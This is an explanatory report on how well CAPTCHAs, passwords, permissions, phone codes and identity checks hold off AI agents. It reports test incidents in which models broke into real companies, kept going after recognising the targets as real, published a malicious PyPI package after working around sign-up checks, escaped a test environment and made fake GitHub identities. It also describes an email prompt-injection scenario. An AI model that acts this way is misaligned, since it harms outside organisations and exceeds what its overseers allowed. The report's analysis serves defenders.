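CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It measures only how well a visitor performs a task, and the website treats success as evidence that the visitor is a person. That inference is sound only while programs do the task much worse than people, or at much greater cost. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls the original premise "economic rather than cryptographic", because the task was supposed to be cheap for a person and expensive for software.

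### From puzzles to reputation

Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted letters, but this no longer separates people from good models. *HLL*, a benchmark published in June (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and four of the models transcribed the text correctly every time. Designers had long since moved on to grids of photographs, and then to interactive puzzles in which the visitor drags a piece into a gap or clicks icons in a set order. To solve these puzzles, a program has to recognise the right object, click in the right place and notice how the page has changed.

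Many websites now show most visitors no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives the website a risk score for an action such as logging in, and the website decides how to respond. Google has not published everything that goes into the score, according to *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！* (郑, 2026). Cloudflare's Turnstile runs small checks in the visitor's browser and issues a single-use token, which the website's server must confirm within 300 seconds. Cloudflare may still reject a visitor who completes those checks if other signals look suspicious. AIMultiple reports that Cloudflare also scores each request from 1 to 99 and treats anything under 30 as a probable bot.

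These scores can draw on the visitor's device, network connection and earlier requests, so an agent on an unfamiliar server might score badly even if it can solve any puzzle. A person with an unusual browser might also be treated as a bot. The tests therefore depend less on what visitors can do and more on what they have, as a password does. Ability still matters, because some systems also judge how a visitor types and moves the mouse, and a program could get better at that.

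### What the benchmarks found

In 2025, people were still far better than AI agents at solving CAPTCHA puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0% of its puzzles, compared with 93.3% for people. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Halligan that solved 60.7% of a larger set. More than a quarter of Halligan's failures were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels out of place or a count off by one.

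Models from early 2026 did better. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0% on clean pages. Its score fell to 79.2% when the researchers surrounded the puzzle with distracting content, and to 62.0% on harder versions of five of the puzzle types.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) tested people and programs on the same 4,000 puzzles through the same interface. The two people tested averaged 94.1%, and three general-purpose commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on CAPTCHAs scored 71.7%.

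| Benchmark | Date | Sample | Best program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 2025 | 225 puzzles of 20 types | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 2025 | 2,600 puzzles of 26 types | 60.7% | Solving times only |
| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | Ten types, on clean pages | 90.0% | None in the main results |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 4,000 puzzles of 20 types | 71.7% | 94.1% |

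Each benchmark used different puzzles and rules, so the table does not show a trend. The drop from 90.0% to 71.7% between June and September doesn't mean that programs got worse.

The small model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored only 11.4% before its special training, mainly because it usually failed to submit an answer. A low score can therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the format, which training removes quickly. After training, the model matched or beat people on four of the twenty puzzle types, and most of the remaining gap came from a few types. A website could use the types that still separate people from models, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes new puzzles based on the remaining differences between people and agents. But anyone can train a model on a new puzzle once it is in wide use.

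Song and colleagues also provide the best evidence that CAPTCHAs could still block programs that find the right answers. In a separate test, they accepted an answer only if the clicks and drags before it fitted the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 45.0%. Without a human score under the same rules, though, nobody can tell how many real customers such a check would turn away.

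All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra. On September 7, 2026, an OpenAI employee showed Astra finishing all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. Lausson (2026) also reported this in *I'm Not a Robot*. Some levels involved parking a car or keeping to a rhythm. The demonstration did not show the full set-up, so it is unclear whether Astra worked only from what was on the screen. 郑 considers Astra's results on standard tests better evidence. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model can find a named item on a screen, Astra scored 92.7%, against 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If that skill carries over to CAPTCHAs, misses of a few pixels should become rarer.

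### Why live websites give different results

In the same week as the Astra demonstration, Anthropic published the transcript of a hacking test in which the testers had accidentally left its Mythos 5 model with internet access. The model tried to plant a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, which required an account. Writing the package was easy, but the model spent hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript on the sign-up CAPTCHA, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, describes it going over the same images, unable to identify the shape that was the odd one out, until the challenge expired.

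Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 did eventually upload the package. The CAPTCHA delayed a model that could easily write malware, but it didn't keep the malware out. One case can't establish how often such delays occur, but it does show that skill at hacking is a poor guide to skill at CAPTCHAs.

Time limits are one reason live results differ from benchmark scores. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three late-2025 models on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, the version with photo grids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 did worst largely because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out.

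Roundtable's success rates also depend on the number of attempts. An agent passed a trial by solving a single challenge, and it was supposed to get up to five, though the agents often tried more. The success rates for individual challenges were much lower than those for whole trials. Claude passed 47.1% of the ordinary grids, 21.2% of those that replaced pictures after a click, and none of those in which an object could spread over several squares. The sample was also small. If Roundtable divided its 75 trials equally, each model had 25, and Claude beat Gemini by one trial.

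A real website may allow fewer attempts than a benchmark does, or treat a visitor as more suspicious after each failure. It may also combine a puzzle with the invisible checks described above, which most benchmarks leave out. But a benchmark can also understate what a model could do with better tools. In MirrorCAPTCHA, a 2026 benchmark of 1,000 puzzles, every agent that used one popular browser-control program scored zero on six of the eighteen puzzle types. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the program's inability to make fine movements.

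Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* reports that many agents refused to attempt CAPTCHAs, but that most could easily solve them when they did try. When an agent refuses, its developer's policy is what stops it, though the website's owner may credit the CAPTCHA. An agent built by someone else may not follow that policy.

Evidence on invisible checks comes mainly from companies that sell them. In the same study, Roundtable ran 150 bot sessions against each of five detection systems. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the bots, and Roundtable's own product ranked first. In November 2026, Resemble AI reported that six existing tools had caught only 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents, while its own product flagged at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, points out that Resemble AI did not give a sample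 size or say how often the tools mistook people for bots. Roundtable did not measure such mistakes either.

Many websites barely check whether a visitor is a program. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites. It found that 65.3% of the sites let in all ten and only 2.4% had full protection (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). This only partly supports the substitution argument, because a website that lets a program read its pages may still refuse to give it an account.

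### Why keep a test that programs can pass?

Programs could get past CAPTCHAs long before they could solve them, because their owners could pay people to solve them. Motoyama and colleagues studied these paid services in 2010 and found prices of around $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Since people were solving the puzzles, making them harder for computers didn't stop the services. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had also gotten a person, a TaskRabbit worker, to help with a CAPTCHA during a test.

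Even a price that low deters some abuse. A CAPTCHA that costs a tenth of a cent to solve makes fake accounts unprofitable for a spammer who earns a twentieth of a cent from each, though not for one who earns a whole cent. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, argues that they remain useful because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. The company has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound for abuse that depends on volume. CAPTCHAs also still stop simple scripts, which don't contain an AI model.

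CAPTCHAs also slow down real users, who often get them wrong. In a study published in 2023, Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve about 14,000 CAPTCHAs, and those who typed distorted text got it right only 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the version. People take from 3.1 to 42 seconds to solve a CAPTCHA, according to Teoh and colleagues. At 20 seconds each, a million CAPTCHAs take people more than 5,500 hours. At the 2010 price, an attacker could have had the same million solved for about $1,000.

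A website with heavy spam might reasonably accept that trade, especially if it shows the puzzle only to suspicious visitors. The trade is much harder to justify if the aim is to stop a single capable agent. An agent that wants one email account has to pass one CAPTCHA, perhaps after several failures, and can then use the account for years. CAPTCHAs therefore work better as a limit on how many accounts a program can easily open than as a way to reserve accounts for people.

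### Proving that there is a real phone, or a real person

Two proposed successors to these tests do not depend on a task that programs do badly. One is device attestation, in which a phone or computer proves it is genuine. A chip in the device holds a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature. In 2022, Apple introduced a version called Private Access Tokens. It puts intermediaries between the device and the website, so the website learns that the device is genuine but not whose it is.

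Attestation relies on a secret, so even a more intelligent program can't forge a phone's signature if the cryptography is sound and the chip keeps its key secret. But the signature is evidence only of a phone, so an agent that operates a real one might pass without a person holding it. Somebody with a hundred phones also has a hundred valid devices, so the strength of attestation against bulk abuse depends mostly on the price of phones.

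The other successor is the personhood credential. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer should give each person no more than one credential, and people should be able to use it without letting websites or the issuer track them. One way to do this has four steps:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and have not already received a credential.
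2. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone performs a calculation called a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the website that the phone holds a number signed by the issuer, but reveals neither the number nor the signature.
4. The phone also sends a pseudonym computed from the secret number and the website's address. The same website always receives the same pseudonym, so it can spot a second account. Two websites receive different pseudonyms and can't match them.

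The credential's issuer may know the person's name but not which websites they visit. The website knows that it is dealing with one real person, but not who that person is. This protects privacy, but a bank could not satisfy its regulator with the credential alone. A website can ban the pseudonym but can't identify the person behind it to sue them.

The best-known personhood credential is World ID, which launched publicly in 2023 and scans people's irises to check that nobody enrols twice. Governments might also start issuing these credentials. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these wallets could carry a personhood credential, though proving someone's age or nationality is different from proving that they have only one account.

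None of this stops people from lending or selling their credentials. Issuers could require a face or fingerprint scan on the owner's phone for each use, which would make it harder to sell a credential outright, but the owner could still approve each request for a fee. Adler and colleagues also see credentials as a way to show that an agent acts for a real person, in which case the person is meant to hand the work to software.

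Even if some people lent out their credentials, requiring credentials would hinder a spammer, who needs thousands of them, much more than a single agent with a human helper. An agent without a helper would have real difficulty if every service it needed required a credential, but the web that DataDome tested was far from having such a requirement.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would give current agents and a broad sample of people the same live check, with the same time limits and number of attempts. The sample should include older users, disabled users and people with unusual browsers. Someone who doesn't sell bot detection should run the test, using agents that don't refuse the check.

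An evaluation of a detector would have to report both how many agents got in and how many people were wrongly kept out. A high detection rate means little without the second number. For example, if agents make up 1% of a website's visitors, a detector might flag 98.8% of those agents, as Resemble AI says its product does. If it also flagged 5% of people, about five in six of the visitors it flagged would be human. If it flagged only 0.01% of people, almost all the flagged visitors would be agents.

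The test should also record the cost of each successful entry. A CAPTCHA still usefully separates people from programs if nearly all people pass quickly and an agent must spend more to get in than it would pay a human solver. The equivalent figure for personhood credentials is the price at which owners will rent them out. A credential that rents for a few cents would be little better than a CAPTCHA, while a price of hundreds of dollars would stop most spam.

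## Passwords, security keys and permissions

A long random password stops the best AI model of 2026 as surely as it stops a ten-line script, provided the password is the only way into the account. But AI agents got into real companies' systems that year without anyone giving them a password, because some passwords were weak, some credentials were exposed, and some services required no password.

### How a login works

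When someone sets a password, a careful service stores only a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. At each login, the service hashes what the visitor typed and checks whether the two hashes match. A random password of 12 keyboard characters is one of about 5 × 10²³ possibilities. A program that had stolen the hash and could test a trillion guesses a second would need about 15,000 years to try them all. Passwords that people make up are much easier to guess because people are predictable.

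A one-time code adds a second check. Some services text a random code to the user's phone, while others rely on an app. At set-up, the service and the app store the same secret number, and every 30 seconds each computes a six-digit code from that number and the time. The service lets the user in if the codes match.

A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of keys. The technical standard for passkeys is W3C's *Web Authentication*, and its third version became final on August 25, 2026, according to PPC Land. A passkey login has five steps:

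1. When the user enrols, a device or program called an authenticator creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends to the website.
2. At each login, the website's server sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
3. The user agrees, usually by touching the device or unlocking it with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The authenticator signs the challenge with the private key and sends back the signature, but never the key.
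5. The server checks the signature with the public key.

A thief who copies the website's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in. An old signature won't work either, because the next challenge will be different. CADE's *W3C publishes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard* adds that a credential for one website does not simply work on another, which makes it harder to trick people with a fake login page.

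All of this makes passkeys very hard to steal, but it doesn't necessarily stop software from using them. The authenticator can be a phone or a hardware key, but Gupta's *WebAuthn Level 3* also lists password managers, which are programs.

| Login method | What a program needs | Step that needs a body or an object |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The password | None |
| Texted code | The code, before it expires | Usually a phone or SIM card to receive the message |
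| Code from an app | The app's secret number | None, once someone has copied the number into software |
| Passkey in a password manager | Control of the unlocked password manager | None, unless unlocking it takes a fingerprint or face |
| Passkey in a hardware key | A connection to the key | The key itself, and usually a touch |

Most logins therefore do not require a human. NIST's official US guidelines require one factor at the lowest level of assurance and two distinct factors at the next. At both levels, the aim is confidence that whoever is logging in controls the authenticator, so an agent that controls it meets the standard.

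A hardware key that requires a touch is an obstacle to a program running on a remote machine, but usually only at login. The service then gives the browser a session token, and later requests carry that token instead of a new signature. One touch can therefore cover everything done in that session until it expires, unless the service requires authentication again before sensitive actions.

### What permissions can limit

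After a login, the service still has to decide what the account may do. Many organisations do this with roles, which are named sets of permissions such as "researcher" or "administrator". A token can also carry scopes, which list the operations it allows, such as reading a calendar. When a request arrives, the server checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, then compares the request with the scopes. If the scopes allow only reading and the agent asks to delete an appointment, the server refuses.

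The server compares the token's scopes with those the request requires, using a few lines of ordinary code that take no account of the agent's reasons, so a more capable agent gets the same result. The agent also can't widen the token by editing it. Some tokens are random strings that point to a record on the server, which the agent can't change. Others contain the list of scopes and a digital signature, and any edit makes the signature invalid. A correctly limited token therefore restricts a superhuman agent as tightly as a simple script, provided that the server's software has no flaw and the agent has no other credential.

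Scopes specify which operations an agent may perform, but people also care what those operations are used for, and better cryptography can't fix this weakness. A token that lets an agent email customers lets it send them the right invoice or the wrong one. Least privilege helps by keeping the list of operations short, but a user who wants the job finished quickly may grant every permission.

### When the agent already has access

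An agent working in a browser where its user has already logged in doesn't need to enter a password. This is how an agent normally gets past a login when its user cooperates, and it doesn't mean that security has failed.

But an outsider may be able to misdirect such an agent without getting a password. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her unread email, and one message contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward her latest bank statement to a certain address. The model receives both her request and the message as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. If the model follows the planted instruction, the mail server receives a valid request from a valid session and sends the statement.

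Security researchers call this prompt injection. Stronger passwords don't prevent it because the agent is authorized to use the account. Training a model to ignore planted text lowers the risk. A token that allows reading but not sending would prevent this particular theft. The outsider could also be another agent, which would then be acting through an account it could not have opened itself.

### Exposed credentials and missing locks

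Agents have also got into systems without permission. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In July, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation. In these tests, the model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied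 the test environment.

In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company instead and attacked it. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. The model eventually identified the system as real in all four runs, but never stopped for that reason.

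In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by using credentials the company had left readable. It stopped after identifying the target as real. In the second incident, the malicious package that Mythos 5 published also captured a security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into its systems.

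Anthropic attributes the break-ins to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and found no use of complex vulnerabilities. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether well-kept passwords and keys stop agents. Six runs out of 141,006 is also not a success rate, because nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. The 9,000 targets are more informative, because an agent with no particular target can search until it finds a careless owner, much as an agent looking for hosting can search for the least careful provider.

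Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity.

A stolen credential can also give an agent what it would otherwise have to buy. The Hacker News' *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (2026) describes a case reported by METR in which an attacker got past the login of an app built around AI agents, took an API key and used $600,000 worth of AI over three weeks. The attacker was presumably a person, but an agent could have used the key just as well, without a bank account or passport. Such access lasts only until the owner notices the charges.

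### Tests on better-defended systems

Weak passwords and forgotten keys are easy to fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two tests on systems whose builders had taken more care.

Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. Its protections included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy, unlike an earlier test network, had no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login credentials for the network and had to gain administrative control of its research systems.

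OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At that price, attackers with access to such a model could afford to try many networks.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the result measures what the model can do rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares them to an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about moving around inside a network than about getting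 in from outside. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was also off, because it worked badly in the simulation.

The most important condition is probably that the network had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Other evidence suggests that a team might have made a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a perfect average score at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

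Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's finding that the same model beat a network with strong controls every time it finished. But the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and the model may not have had a head start against Irregular's targets.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the institute's other test, a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not be able to read.

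The agents succeeded by finding a configuration mistake that let one user impersonate others. One model found the full five-step route for under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The researcher's role was supposed to limit the agents as a scoped token does, but that limit depended on the configuration being correct.

The institute also ran the monitoring it uses on its live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. The outcome might have been different if someone had been ready to act on those alerts.

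### Bad management or too many flaws?

None of these cases suggests that an agent broke the mathematics behind a strong password or a passkey. People disagree about how reassuring this is. Optimists think secrets are strong but badly managed, so organisations that manage them well will be safe. Pessimists think software and its configuration contain so many flaws that a capable agent will nearly always find a way around the secret.

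Real-world attacks so far give grounds for optimism. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks it has seen. AI has mostly made old mistakes more dangerous, because an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

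This evidence has two gaps. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which are weaker than the models AISI tested. The NCSC also depends largely on attacks that somebody noticed, and it describes current tools as noisy, so its figures would be less likely to include a quiet intrusion through an unknown flaw.

The pessimists can point to the AISI tests, in which agents got through systems that competent engineers had tried to make secure. They can also cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment, then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

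The number of flaws can fall, though. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. It is alarming that there were so many, but each patch also protects anyone who installs it. Agents that find flaws for defenders could eventually make passwords and other secrets more reliable than they are now.

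Bad management explains most of the recorded break-ins, and an organisation that fixed its passwords and exposed keys would stop many agents. That might not stop the best models of December 2026, especially once they had a foothold. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, or exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems. Zero Energy is evidence that models can devise new attacks, but the pessimistic view needs evidence from many real systems, which one simulated network can't provide.

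Organisations with good defences could provide that evidence by letting the strongest agents attack their live systems, with the agents' safeguards off and strict limits on what they may touch. The agents would start outside the network with no credentials, and the usual security team would respond as it would to a real attack. For each success, the testers would record whether the agent used a badly kept secret, a configuration mistake or an unknown software flaw, and how long the agent stayed in the system before someone removed it.

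The organisations would then fix the weaknesses the agents found and repeat the test. If break-ins became rare after two or three rounds, the problem was mostly bad management. If agents kept finding new routes after every repair, even the strongest secrets would offer little protection without people or software watching for intruders. In its next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold. This will help to distinguish breaking into a network from moving around inside it, though still in a simulation.

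## Opening accounts: phone codes, documents and customer checks

The owner of a hijacked account may notice and lock the intruder out, so an agent operating for a long time would do better with its own account. To open one, it has to pass the company's sign-up checks, which range from trivial ones to those required by law.

| Check at sign-up | What the applicant supplies | What the company learns |
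|---|---|---|
| Email | An address that can receive a message | Almost nothing |
| Phone code | A number that can receive a text | The applicant controls a phone number, or knows someone who does |
| Payment card | A working card | A bank or card company has accepted somebody as a customer |
| Document and live photo | Pictures of an identity document and of a face | A named person probably exists and is probably taking part |
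| Full bank check | Personal details that the law lists, which the bank must verify | Who the customer is, to a reasonable standard |

A card check relies on the issuing bank, which usually had to find out who the cardholder is. A hosting company that accepts the card may never find out itself. An agent with no sponsor can therefore be stopped by banking rules even at a company they don't cover, unless the company accepts something like cryptocurrency.

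### The price of a phone number

Platforms text codes to new users partly to confirm that a person is signing up. But some businesses keep thousands of SIM cards and will receive the code for anyone who pays. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek and colleagues, introduced an index of what these businesses charge in 197 countries for codes from more than 500 platforms.

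In the year to July 2025, the average price of one phone-code verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. These prices don't include passing a document check.

The codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. At ten cents a try, each verified account would cost about 48 cents with the first vendor and 11 cents with the second. Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of SIM. Many platforms block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

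Phone-verified accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and because of photo ID rules. A phone code is therefore a better check where the phone company has already checked the customer's documents. Even so, a single account is still cheap, and as with CAPTCHAs, the cost matters mainly to someone opening many. At $4.93 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $49,300.

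### How Mythos 5 got an account on PyPI

An agent with no money can't pay even ten cents, which mattered in the second of Anthropic's July 2026 incidents, when Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The model had found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. If it published a package under that name, the company's machines would install it.

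A PyPI account required an email address, the email providers the model tried wanted a phone number, and a phone number cost money. A follow-up that Anthropic published in September numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881, which shows how long each part took:

1. By action 69, the model had decided to publish the package.
2. From about action 85 to action 300, it tried many email providers.
3. From about action 300 to action 560, it looked for a phone number. It failed to find a free one, then tried to get money through payment processors and by searching for cryptocurrency. This also failed.
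4. It went back to looking for an email provider and found a free one whose addresses PyPI had not blocked.
5. It registered with PyPI, after the long struggle with the CAPTCHA, and published the package at around action 1,400.

The phone check and the payment requirement stopped the model wherever it encountered either one. They didn't protect PyPI, because PyPI accepted an email address from a provider that required neither. PyPI blocked a list of email providers, but the list was incomplete.

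PyPI did better after the account was open. According to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, traced the upload to July 18 and found PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. Fifteen outside machines had installed it by then. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages, including the company whose credentials the model later used.

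In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had believed it was in a simulation. In September the company withdrew that claim as too strong, because the model had explained away a great deal of evidence that the internet it was using was real. Anthropic also went back to an early point in the transcript and asked the model what it was doing. The model replied that it would stop if it met what looked like genuine identity verification. This reply is not reassuring, because Anthropic found that the model's answers often contradicted each other.

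An incident later the same month suggests that GitHub, where programmers share code, is no harder to join. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Mythos 5 created several fake identities there to press a software project into accepting malicious code, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. A human maintainer refused the code. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so an agent that passes a sign-up check can give access to others that never face it.

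Both tests ran without the safeguards that normally come with the models. They show what a capable agent can do on real websites, but not how often the public versions would try to do it.

### Why ten providers are easier to get past than one

Mythos 5 could afford to fail with many email providers because it needed only one. Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose each provider wrongly admits an applicant with probability *p* = 0.2, and the agent can apply to *k* = 10 of them. If the providers decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is (1 − *p*)^*k*, or 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.11. The chance that at least one admits the agent is

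1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* ≈ 0.89.

A check that stops four applicants in five therefore stops only about one in nine of those who can try it in ten places.

Providers can change this by sharing a fraud list. Suppose the agent applies to one provider at a time. After each refusal, there is a probability *q* that the provider lists the agent, and from then on everyone refuses it. To get in at the third provider, for example, the agent needs two refusals that don't put it on the list, followed by a success. Adding up the chances for each provider in turn gives

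*p*(1 − *r*^*k*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

| Chance that a refusal puts the agent on the list | Chance of getting in with 10 providers | With 100 providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | Almost 1 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An agent that keeps applying will almost certainly open an account somewhere unless providers share a list of refused applicants. Even if that list catches only half of refusals, having ninety more providers to try makes practically no difference to the agent's chance of getting an account.

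The list works only if it identifies an agent that applies again. If the agent can present itself as somebody new each time, the first formula applies, so a list of names is much less useful than a list of identifiers that are hard to change.

Providers' decisions can also be linked when they don't share a list. Suppose half of all forged documents fool each provider 40% of the time, and the other half never fool any provider. The average admission rate is still 20%, but an agent that takes one forgery to ten providers is accepted by at least one only about half the time, because half the forgeries fail everywhere.

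### What banks have to find out

Banks are less independent of one another than email providers, and the law is part of the reason. The US rule is in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. Before opening an account for an individual, a bank must obtain four things:

- a name
- a date of birth
- a home or business address, with exceptions for people who have neither
- an identification number, which is a taxpayer number for Americans and can be a passport number for others

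The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, well enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It can look at documents, such as an unexpired driver's license, or compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database. It can also ask other banks for references or, under certain conditions, rely on another financial institution's check. It must find out whether the customer is on government lists of suspected terrorists, and it must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

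Shared records make it harder to try the same false identity at bank after bank, but relying on another institution's check can spread a mistake.

The rule allows for customers who open accounts without appearing in person. It does not require a live photo, and it leaves the bank to decide how to deal with the extra risk. If the customer is a company, the bank may accept documents showing that the company exists, though separate rules on company ownership can require more.

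An agent that applied openly, with no person or company behind it, could not truthfully answer most of the bank's questions. Federal regulators could change this without new legislation, because the rule lets them exempt types of account if the Treasury agrees. They would have to consider whether an exemption was consistent with safe banking and the purposes of the law against money laundering.

The European Union's counterpart is its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, which is due to apply from July 2027. It requires a customer's full name, place and date of birth, nationality and usual residence. A bank can verify these with an identity document or with an approved form of electronic identification.

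The EU's digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents, should eventually make electronic identification common. But Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the December 24 deadline. By December 2, a Latvian official said practically no country would be ready, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The wallet will also be optional, so for years banks will need other ways to check people.

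The US bank rule does not apply to companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. In practice, providers would have had to ask all customers enough to tell which ones were foreign. The rule was still a proposal in mid-2025, and President Trump had by then revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. Without a binding rule, a cloud company can decide how much to ask. It has a commercial reason to ask something, because a customer with a false name may not pay the bill, but that reason is weaker if the company takes payment in advance.

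### Checking a face through a camera

Most people who open an account online prove their identity remotely. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards institute wrote mainly for government services, divide the process into three steps:

1. **Resolution:** The service collects enough details and documents to single out one person.
2. **Validation:** It checks that the documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records.
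3. **Verification:** It checks that the applicant is the person to whom the documents belong, for example by comparing a face with the photo on a license.

The service then sends a notice to an address or phone number it has checked, which may alert the real person if someone else is using their identity.

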